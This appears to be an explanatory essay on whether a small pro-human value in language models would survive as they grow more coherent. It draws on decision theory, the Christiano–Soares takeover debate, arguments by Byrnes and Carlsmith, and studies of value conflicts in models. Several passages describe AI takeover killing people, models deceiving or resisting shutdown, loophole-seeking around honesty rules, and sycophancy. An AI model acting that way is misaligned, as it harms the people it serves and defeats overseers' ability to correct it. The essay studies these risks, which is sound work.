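# Would a weak pro-human value keep its share as language models become more coherent?

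## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and AI agents, show some regularity when asked to choose between two outcomes. Researchers therefore describe them as having preferences, and study how a model trades one thing it favours against another. But the same model may choose differently when the question is reworded, the options swap places, or the question is repeated. Later models may choose more consistently, and it is not obvious what would then happen to a preference that has only a little influence now.

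Suppose that when a system's other aims conflict with human survival or welfare, it chooses the pro-human option 1 percent of the time (a figure invented for easy arithmetic). It does so because it has a minor pro-human value, which is a preference for humans surviving and faring well that has a small influence on its choices. Now suppose that further training, or the system's own revision of its preferences, produces a successor whose choices fit together much better. What can an observer infer from the 1 percent about how much the successor would do for people?

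### A share of what?

The 1 percent in the example is a share of choices, the fraction of decisions that go the way a given value favours. An observer can find it by counting. A weight, by contrast, is the multiplier on a value inside a utility function, which scores outcomes so that the preferred outcome always has the higher score. A share of resources is the fraction of a system's resources, such as energy, money and computing time, that it spends on a given value. People who depended on the successor would care mostly about the share of resources.

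These quantities can differ greatly even in a simple system. Suppose a system divides electricity between a town and a data centre. It scores each outcome as 0.01 times the benefit to the town plus 0.99 times the benefit to the data centre, where one unit of benefit is the good a megawatt-hour ordinarily does. It makes 100 decisions. In 50 of them, it allocates a megawatt-hour that would do one unit of good on either side. Sending it to the town scores 0.01 and sending it to the data centre scores 0.99, so the data centre gets it. In the other 50, it decides whether to power the town's water pump, which needs only a kilowatt-hour, a thousandth of a megawatt-hour, to do the town a full unit of good. Sending the kilowatt-hour to the pump scores 0.01 and sending it to the data centre scores 0.00099, so the pump gets it.

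The town had a weight of 1 percent. It won half of the decisions but received 0.05 of the 50.05 megawatt-hours, or about 0.1 percent. The system applied one formula a hundred times, without confusion or chance. If only one of the hundred decisions had concerned the pump, the town's share of the choices would have been 1 percent, as in the running example, and it would have received about one part in 100,000 of the power.

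A weight has meaning only once someone has fixed a scale for each value. Counting the town's benefit in units a thousand times smaller reduces its multiplier from 0.01 to 0.00001 without changing any of the system's decisions. So no one can check whether "the value keeps its 1 percent" until those scales are fixed.

### Preferences and utility

The remaining vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone rates one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.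 The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. When writers say that a model "prefers" something, they mean a pattern like this, whether or not the model has any experience.

Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. People's preferences are often incomplete. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes this from indifference by testing whether a slight improvement to one option breaks the tie. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding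 album may stay torn when a dollar is added to the egg. That person has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which makes their preferences incomplete. Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" hides such gaps, because the model will pick one whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

Transitivity requires that an agent that rates A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also rate A at least as high as C. The most familiar violation is a preference cycle. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes a creature that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. It would pay a little to swap its apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to swap the pear for an apple, leaving it with an apple and less money. Cycles can arise systematically when an agent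 uses a different criterion for each comparison. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a car buyer compares the first car with the second by speed, the second with the third by safety, and the third with the first by beauty.

If an agent's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, we can give each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function. If a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok, we can give Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff the numbers 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 500. Both sets work because the numbers represent only the order of the traveller's preferences, not how strong they are.

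Decision theorists use risk to measure the distances between options. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, the lottery is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok. This average is an expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok comes out at 4, but the traveller's choices don't change. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, which is why the town's multiplier could shrink a thousandfold without any effect.

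In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires, for example, that a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to one between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Continuity excludes outcomes so bad that even the tiniest chance of them spoils any gamble, or so good that it makes any gamble worth taking.

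Real models answer inconsistently, so Mazeika and colleagues fit a version of utility with noise in it. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. Φ equals 0.01 at about −2.33. On this model, a pro-human option that wins 1 percent of repeated contests against the same rival trails it by 2.33 times the combined noise. A gap of 2.33 with noise of 1 gives that result, and so does a gap of 233 with noise of 100. The count fixes the ratio and leaves both numbers open. The power system, meanwhile, could reach 1 percent with no noise at all.

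### What "more coherent" means

Coherence is the degree to which a system's preferences fit together. A system becomes more coherent as its choices show fewer cycles and fewer unexplained reversals, and follow one standard more consistently across wordings and contexts.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She guesses that if it became coherent, it would more likely settle on a single rate than acquire a wholly new desire. That rate might be twelve, but eleven or fourteen would be equally coherent. Another of her cases shows why the definition needs the word "unexplained". A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no inconsistency to repair if the day is part of what it cares about, but an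 observer who did not know this would think it kept changing its mind.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "coherent" in another sense, to mean that a model's errors lean in one direction rather than scatter. It finds that smarter models are not consistently more coherent in this sense, but they could still have fewer preference cycles.

Coherence is also distinct from capability. A program that ranks all options alphabetically has complete and transitive preferences but hardly any abilities, while a chess champion may have circular preferences about holidays. Whether the two rise together in language models has to be measured. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same, though the pattern was less clear without the models that strongly favour whichever option is in a certain position.

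Grace uses "goal-directedness" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A system can be coherent without being goal-directed. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to that exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. Grace guesses that such creatures would be rare in practice, and that a system with ordinary preferences would usually become more goal-directed as it became more coherent, because it would stop undoing its own work. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, as a model's willingness to use an ability it already has when a larger task requires it, and reports that most models are not fully goal-directed in this sense.

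The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that decision theory in its usual form sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Reversing the sign of every number in a coherent agent's utility function produces an agent with the opposite preferences, which satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions just as well, so an agent that always ranked human extinction above human survival could be perfectly coherent.

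### Why a tiny share could matter

Writers on this question usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, with resources on an astronomical scale. At that scale, very small fractions are large amounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives some figures in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone now alive. The Sun gives off roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 800 gigawatts is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of its output. A system that captured all of that output and gave up a millionth of it would give up about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

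The share a system would need to give up depends on how much power it controls. A system that controlled only 80 terawatts would need to give up 1 percent to supply the same 800 gigawatts. Those 800 gigawatts cover only the energy human bodies use, with nothing for farms or houses.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because doing so would take little of its resources. The fraction would be the same as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault does not send $77 to whoever asks, because he would have to want to. A minor pro-human value, if it survived, would make a superintelligence want to leave Earth its sunlight. For the people alive today, then, whether that value's share is 1 percent or a millionth might matter less than whether it has any share at all.

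### Three possible answers

The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated a closely related question in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. They disagreed about whether an AI would give even a tiny fraction of its resources to weaker beings. There are three possible answers for the running example.

The proportional answer is that the successor gives people about 1 percent, or at least an amount that rises and falls with today's figure. Grace's creature with the red balls behaves roughly this way, since its final rate lies within its starting range. Anyone who gives this answer still has to say whether the 1 percent is a share of choices, weight or resources.

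The second answer is compression toward zero. A model that once settled occasional conflicts in people's favor now settles them all in favor of its larger aims, and people end up with far less than 1 percent, possibly nothing. The power system gave the larger aims every megawatt-hour that could do equal good on either side.

The last answer is that no valid prediction is possible from the 1 percent alone, because systems with the same record of choices can differ internally and so change in different ways. Grace compares them to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is deadlocked because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. A passer-by who sees only the parked cars can't tell which one will drive off, or whether it will head for the mountain or the sea.

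## The arguments for and against extrapolating from present behaviour

In his debate with Soares, Christiano drew his main evidence from people rather than language models. He was disputing only the narrow claim that an AI which had taken power would care so little about humans that it would kill them just for their atoms. By "kindness" he meant caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and about what they want. He suggested several informal measures of kindness, but gave no rule for converting between them: the share of its resources a mind would use to help weak agents, how heavily it weighs that preference against its others, and, if we picture the mind as an economy of smaller agents, the fraction of them that are kind.

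### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Humans kill cows because they gain something substantial from it, and Christiano thinks they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He also thinks humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting what weak agents want. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, so he found it odd to be that confident that the next smart minds would be a million times less kind.

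He also argued that a mind with messy preferences has many chances to contain a kind one. If each part of a mind's preferences had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one of ten parts was kind would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent. With a thousand parts it would be 63 percent, and with 5,000 over 99 percent. But if either all the parts were kind or none were, the chance would stay at one in a thousand regardless of their number. Having more parts also gives each one less influence, and on average a thousandth of them would be kind however many there were. So this argument supports expecting some kindness, but it doesn't show that there would be much.

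Christiano thinks selection has little effect on very weak values, because acting on them uses almost none of a mind's resources, so whether a mind has them depends on quirks of how it forms. He sees no reason to think AI training is less likely than evolution to produce such values, since developers train models to imitate people and reward them for doing things people like.

Christiano argues that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will spare it, so the question doesn't arise from a human quirk. He agrees that "humans like art, so AIs will like art" would be open to the objection that humans are treating their own peculiarities as typical, since a species with some other quirk would expect AIs to share that one instead. Yudkowsky had pointed to about ten accidents of human development that encouraged kindness, such as the need to trade favours. Christiano drew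 the opposite lesson from the list, that if many factors add up to kindness, a species that lacks some of them will probably have others.

His argument is easier to test as a list of premises. Some of them depend on how a system's values are mixed. A different ranking of values may win each time by chance, the values may be combined in one utility function, parts of the system may bargain and be able to block one another, or each value may matter mainly in certain situations. The words in italics identify the mechanism or evidence that tests a premise.

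1. Humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weak agents want.
2. A mind with many loosely related preferences probably has at least one kind preference. *(Chance, bargaining)*
3. Training puts almost no pressure on a tiny amount of kindness.
4. A preference with a tiny influence on a mind goes on receiving at least a tiny share of its resources. *(Chance, one utility function, bargaining)*

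If all of these premises hold, a powerful AI would probably spend at least a trillionth of its resources on people. Christiano never separately defends the last premise, which matters most for the running example.

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. People might die in a conflict during the takeover, or because AIs that cared a little failed to coordinate, or because an AI had a preference such as spite. He also concedes that developers keep training an AI as it becomes smart, whereas evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever. He accepts that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability will eventually stop being kind.

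### The "95 percent nice" argument

Soares also conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would do it in the right way. It might grant every wish that fitted within a small budget, and then only the most careful people would end up alive and well.

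He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that led the fish to develop and learn the meaning of friendship. The fish would then not get what they originally wanted, even though it would cost only $5. A tiny preference can therefore end up with no resources if a similar use for them is slightly better.

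Christiano replied that if most people found that some creatures hated the help they were offering, they would try a different kind of help. He argued that they could avoid murdering the creatures without a perfect theory of what the creatures would want after long reflection. Soares became slightly more inclined to think that an AI with unintended values would keep humans and warp them, and thought Christiano's argument might support at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this.

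Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice, so nobody should count on it to give humanity a respectable share of its resources. They make this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

An assistant could help users 95 percent of the time without having any pro-human value. Suppose it receives 100 requests. In 95 of them, helping the user also serves the assistant's own aims, so it helps. In the other five, helping conflicts with those aims, so it doesn't. Another assistant could have the same record because it cares about its users but misunderstood five of them. If both became more capable, the second would probably help more often, while the first would stop helping as soon as it found better ways to pursue its aims.

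Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish between giving an AI all human values at a low weight and giving it only some of them. The first AI might turn to human welfare once more resources would no longer serve its other values, but the second might never do so. In their example, a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty would repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, and use it only to show how much one missing value can matter. Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might count nearly all life forms equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes. Its other preferences might also distort its concern for people.

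Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Systems with very different motives can have the same record of nice behaviour. *(All four mechanisms)*
2. A far more capable system will have options that it never had in training, and systems with the same record will use them differently. *(Context)*
3. People will flourish only if the system values their flourishing itself, because flourishing people are rarely the most efficient way to achieve anything else. *(One utility function)*
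4. Few of the motives that could produce a nice record include valuing people in the right way. *(Context)*

Different motives could produce the same record of choices, so 95 percent of choices doesn't directly imply 95 percent of anything else. But this doesn't show that people would get nothing. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that few of those motives include the right kind of care. They support it mainly with examples of care going wrong, which don't establish how likely training is to produce those outcomes.

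Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, complains that people worried about AI often treat bad incidents, such as those involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney", as signs that AI is hard to align, but don't treat the scarcity of such incidents, or good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, as signs that it is easy. Someone may reasonably reply that present behaviour tells us little about a superintelligence, but that would apply to the bad incidents too.

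### Does incoherence protect minor values?

If an assistant has a slight concern for people, it may put that concern first in some conflicts today only because it doesn't pursue anything else very hard. If it pursued its main aims consistently, it might stop making these exceptions.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes comes close to this argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He knows of two practical ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can imitate skilled humans, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks today's language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate aren't. But he thinks only consequentialism can produce superintelligence, whether developers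 add it to language models or invent another kind of AI.

In his view, a strong search turns harmless-sounding goals into dangerous ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes making the human's happiness as probable as possible, which might mean forcibly drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes describes how a model's original niceness could fade. He imagines millions of models shut in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, inventing new sciences with no human input. They would have to keep changing their parameters to store what they learned, and would need some objective to decide which new ideas to keep. Eventually, what they had learned by that objective would far outweigh what they had learned from people. Another commenter describes present models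 as "adorably goalless but also incompetent", and thinks it optimistic to assume that their prosocial tendencies will keep counterbalancing their goals while developers work to make them more goal-directed.

Neither says outright that incoherence protects minor values. The argument below combines their premises with Carlsmith's point that an AI constrained to obey the law will, other things being equal, find it harder to make money.

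1. Present models sometimes favour people at the expense of their other aims, because they pursue those aims weakly and inconsistently. *(Chance, context)*
2. Later models will pursue their main aims more consistently. *(Measurements of coherence and goal-directedness)*
3. Exceptions for people cost the main aims something. *(One utility function)*
4. A system that consistently pursues its main aims makes no exceptions that cost them anything. *(One utility function, bargaining, context)*

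If these premises are all true, greater consistency would push the pro-human value's share toward zero. The last premise is the weak one. The power system from the earlier example never deviated from its formula, and it still ran the town's water pump. A coherent system can keep making exceptions for people if people are part of what it values, and it will stop only if its earlier kindness was a lapse in the pursuit of something else. We can't tell from a count of its choices whether it was kind because it valued people or because of such a lapse.

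Christiano's argument about messy preferences depends on a mind having varied values. He mentions incoherence, but the argument doesn't depend on that either, because a mind could have a thousand different values and still trade them off at fixed rates without contradicting itself.

One commenter replied to Byrnes that niceness need not fade. Developers could continue character training, which aims to give a model stable good dispositions, for as long as the model kept learning. The commenter thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that this would keep an AI nice, but is less confident about superintelligence. A model might also reinforce its existing values by interpreting new experiences in light of them, as people do. Byrnes remains sceptical that non-ruthless behaviour would survive unlimited learning of this kind.

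### Why suppose that the value is minor?

Today's assistants rarely act as if a pro-human value had only 1 percent of the influence over their behaviour. Carlsmith writes that fairly basic methods have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well, though imperfectly, to new situations. As of November 2025, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of goals that seemed truly strange. When models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they mostly seemed to pursue recognisable goals, such as being helpful or finishing a task.

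The running example counts only conflicts between human welfare and a system's other aims, and most requests to an assistant involve none. The assistant that helped with 95 requests out of 100 resolved no conflicts in people's favour. A model might also act kindly, and even contain an accurate understanding of kindness, without valuing it, as one participant in the debate with Christiano pointed out.

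A value that is dominant now could also become minor later. If it started with 95 percent of the influence and later training added nothing to it, the later training would need 94 times the influence of the original training to reduce the value's share to 1 percent. A lot of extra computing power would not be enough by itself. Byrnes himself notes that a company can use far more computing power on later training than on the original training without making the original irrelevant.

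These are reasons why the value might be minor, but they don't show that it is. If the pro-human value is in fact dominant, the argument about incoherence supports the opposite conclusion. Human welfare would then be the main aim, and a more consistent system would stop making the exceptions that hurt people.

### How human-like the motives need to be

Carlsmith shares some of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that training will leave AIs with strange motives, but he thinks human concepts may shape those motives more than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Evolution couldn't make humans care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it. But language models learn from human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty from early in their training.

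He accepts that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term aims with extreme force, the result would be roughly worthless to humans, unless those aims put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right". Like Soares's concession about a trillionth, this exception implies that a minor value could make a large difference, provided it is the right one. Neither he nor Soares works out how small the weight could be.

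Carlsmith would rather not depend on an AI's long-term aims at all. His own argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People need AIs that follow instructions safely, and such AIs don't need long-term aims that people would be happy to see pursued without limit.
2. Safe instruction-following depends mostly on an AI's refusal to take certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. *(Context)*
3. Those refusals only have to work in the dangerous situations that the AI actually meets, so the motives behind them can be quite alien.
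4. Good behaviour will carry over to new situations about as well in the first AIs that can greatly speed up safety research as it does in present models. *(Evidence on present conflicts, context)*

He compares such AIs to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

Greater coherence would not necessarily remove these refusals. Carlsmith describes an agent that won't lie now even if its honesty will lead it to tell five lies later. At any given moment, this agent's preferences may contain no cycles, though it would seem inconsistent to someone who assumed it wanted to minimise lying. We could describe it as having a utility function that gives great weight to not lying at that moment, and a different utility function at the next. Carlsmith is very sceptical that abstract arguments about coherence show that powerful AIs can't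 work this way.

Carlsmith is more worried about combining such rules with long-term goals, which people will want some AIs to pursue. An AI that is strongly motivated to reach a goal, but may not lie, will tend to look for a method that doesn't quite count as lying. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to reject opportunities for power.

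Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that no amount of resources can fully satisfy, which would give it a reason to take over. This is Christiano's argument about many parts, applied to ambition instead of kindness. Carlsmith answers that one ambitious preference needn't decide what the AI does, because its reluctance to take certain actions and its aversion to failure might outweigh it. A single preference for kindness could also be outweighed, depending on how much kindness would hinder the AI's other aims. Christiano thought it roughly right that leaving Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion into space by a month, which would matter little to the AI unless it was in a hurry.

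## How language models settle conflicts between values today

Researchers test how a model handles a conflict between values by describing a situation in which acting on one value means going against another, and recording what the model does. Most of these experiments concern everyday values such as security, honesty or kindness rather than human survival. But an observer in the running example would have to work from the same kind of record.

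### Which value wins

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes its conflicts from a psychological theory that arranges ten basic human values in a circle, with opposed values on opposite sides. Power, for example, is opposite universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people and for nature. The researchers chose twelve opposed pairs and wrote three situations for each. In one, an upstream country plans a project that would give it dominance over its region but devastate the ecosystem of its downstream neighbours. OpenAI's GPT-4o expanded each situation into several full stories, and ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered in free text.

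GPT-4o then scored, from 1 to 6, how strongly each answer reflected a given value. Its scores agreed with those of three student raters about as well as the students agreed with one another. Some models express every value more strongly than others do, so the researchers subtracted each model's average score from its results. The adjusted scores show each model's relative emphasis on the different values.

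With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 ranked security first, universalism second and benevolence (care for people one is close to) third. Qwen3-Max had the same top three, but with universalism first. Power and hedonism ranked lowest in both models. So something like concern for humans ranks high in these models, although the questions only compared universalism with power and personal achievement.

The models' value profiles changed with the situation. Universalism scored lower in concrete conflicts than on a standard questionnaire about abstract values in eight of the ten models, by 0.53 points on average, while benevolence scored higher in all ten, by 0.64. When a prompt warned that delay would cause systemic failure and forbade any compromise, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models.

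Instructions had a larger effect. Models scored 2.46 points higher on a value when they spoke for someone who favoured it than when they spoke for that person's opponent. Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by "a single supreme principle", and whichever of the ten values the prompt named came first every time, even power. But the models didn't approve of every value they acted on. They still judged power very slightly negatively on average when invited to praise it, and they still defended universalism when invited to criticise it. Using *CLASH*, a set of high-stakes dilemmas, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that how far a prompt can steer a model toward a value is correlated with the model's existing preferences.

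A researcher named Tim ranked many more values in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He used a public dataset of 43,960 chat questions, each of which gives a model a chance to express two of 3,302 values, such as "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". An automated grader had scored how strongly each answer expressed each value. Tim treated every question as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the statistical method behind chess ratings. It gives each value a strength θ, and the chance that value A beats value B is

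P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

He added a term to account for questions whose wording favoured one side. In Grok-4, "dramatic craft" leads "narrative restraint" by 7.10, which implies that it wins 99.9 percent of their contests. In GPT-4.1-mini, the lead is 1.73, which implies that it wins 85 percent. A value that won 1 percent of its contests against a rival would trail it by about 4.6.

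Tim tested the rankings on contests he had left out when fitting them. They predicted the winner 88.1 percent of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4 percent for o4-mini, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so a single fixed ranking explains rather little of o4-mini's behavior. The method assumes that each value keeps the same strength in every context, which Tim warns may be false. He also reworded borderline requests to appeal to the values a model ranked highly, but this generally made no difference to whether the model refused. He suspects that training has given the models something like hard rules about refusals, which override their other values.

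In this dataset, a value can win a conflict even if the answer scores low on it. For example, a user who was helping the police with a case of suspected child abuse asked how investigators recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and recommended the police's own specialists. The grader gave this answer 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 out of 6 for "experience sharing", so legal justice won.

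### What models endorse and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for a gap between the two in language models. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten wordings. They then turned each question into concrete cases and counted how often the model followed the principle it had endorsed. If a model endorsed a principle in 90 percent of the wordings and followed it in 50 percent of the cases, the gap would be 0.4.

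The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap varied widely by topic. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.203 on fairness questions and 0.617 on questions about returning favours.

Some of this gap is probably not inconsistency. In one example, the general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while in the concrete case the model plays Peter and chooses between Veronica and Flora. A view about what people generally do doesn't commit the model to choosing either woman. In another example, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by swerving into one person, or into two people in a variant. A model that counted each death it caused as heavily as three deaths it allowed would swerve into one person but not two, applying the same standard both times.

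In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers a model may give. They tested 24 models on 16 values, using 3,000 dilemmas from *LitmusValues* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which had shown that the priorities inferred from a model's choices help to predict risky behaviour elsewhere. They ranked each model's values twice, once from abstract comparisons and once from the dilemmas, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

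When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two resulting rankings was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, because the ranking then included only comparisons on which it took a side. Many models showed a similar improvement. But when models could also decline to take a side in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they took a side too rarely to produce much of a ranking.

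Mahajan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. This often made the match worse, and consistently did so in Anthropic's Claude models. They cite an earlier experiment by another team in which a system prompt improved agreement with a target ranking by about 23 percent with three values, but by only about 4 percent with six.

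Zhang and colleagues easily moved any value to first place, but that is a simpler task than keeping sixteen values in order. Preserving a minor value requires the harder kind of instruction, because the value has to stay below the main aims without disappearing.

### What a forced choice hides

Suppose two systems each control a hundred equal budgets. The first spends one whole budget on people and the remaining 99 on its other aims. The second spends 1 percent of every budget on people, so people receive the same total from both. A researcher then asks each system, a hundred times, whether it would rather spend a whole budget on people or on its other aims. The first system chooses people once, but the second never does, because it always gives its other aims more weight than people and the question doesn't let it divide the money.

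A forced choice between two options can therefore show a compromise only in how often each option is chosen, and it may miss the compromise entirely. A ranking built from such choices would put the other aims first in both systems, but it wouldn't show that the second system gives people something every time.

When models can give a neutral answer, many do. In the abstract comparisons that Mahajan and colleagues ran, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48 to 100 percent across models. In the dilemmas, versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave neutral answers almost every time, while Llama models mostly still chose a side. An answer of "depends" could mean that the model lacks a fact it needs, that the value matters only in some contexts, or that the model's preferences are incomplete.

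Some models respond to a conflict between values by asking the user a clarifying question. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports tests of six models on 100 requests that involved such a conflict. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question on 60 of them and fully complied on 35. Llama 3.3 70B asked on 42, and the other four models each asked on 5 or fewer. One of those four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied with all 100. If the researchers had allowed only two answers, they would have recorded a decision from Opus 4.7 on the 60 requests where it made none when free to respond as it liked.

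Free-text answers can contain a compromise. A model could advise the upstream country to build a smaller dam and share the electricity, and a grader could give this answer a moderate score for both power and universalism. Zhang and colleagues' method allows for this, but their profiles show only how each value compares with the model's average. The freedom to compromise may also change which values models favor. According to Mahajan and colleagues, models in the same earlier experiment with system prompts shifted from "protective" values toward "personal" ones once they no longer had to choose between two options.

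### A measured weight on kindness

A few researchers have tried to estimate the weights behind a model's choices. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, come closest to measuring a weight on kindness. They borrowed a model that psychologists had developed to explain why people are polite. In a typical story, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model learns how many stars out of five the expert would really give it, and picks what the expert would say from eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The psychologists' model scores each remark as

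U = ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × face

and the chance of choosing a remark is proportional to e^(αU). The three weights, written ω, add up to 1. Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener, having heard the remark, would give to the true number of stars. Kindness is the number of stars the listener would expect on average. Face, which covers how the speaker comes across, depends on whether the listener would credit the speaker with the right balance between honesty and kindness. A further number, φ, says what balance the speaker wants to convey, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The remaining number, α, says how reliably the speaker picks the remark with the highest score.

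People who were trying to be both informative and kind tended to use indirect remarks, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". These remarks are a compromise between the two goals within a single choice, which can show up because the speaker has eight options instead of two. φ was 0.49 and the weight on face was 0.62 when people were trying only to be informative, compared with 0.36 and 0.54 when they were trying to do both.

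Murthy and colleagues fitted the same formula to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Without instructions about goals, the models strongly favored conveying information. This preference was stronger in models that reasoned briefly before answering (φ was about 0.23 higher), and more reasoning made no further significant difference. In Anthropic's models, the weight on kindness was also significantly lower with a little reasoning than with none. But the comparisons were also between different models (for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it), so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

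Prompts moved the weights in the expected directions, and moved them further than the same goals moved people's. But telling the models to make the listener feel good, rather than give informative feedback, mainly raised the weight on face, while the weight on kindness stayed low. Murthy and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, in which a speaker wants to seem kind more than to make the listener feel better. An observer who only counted kind remarks could mistake this pattern for a larger weight on kindness.

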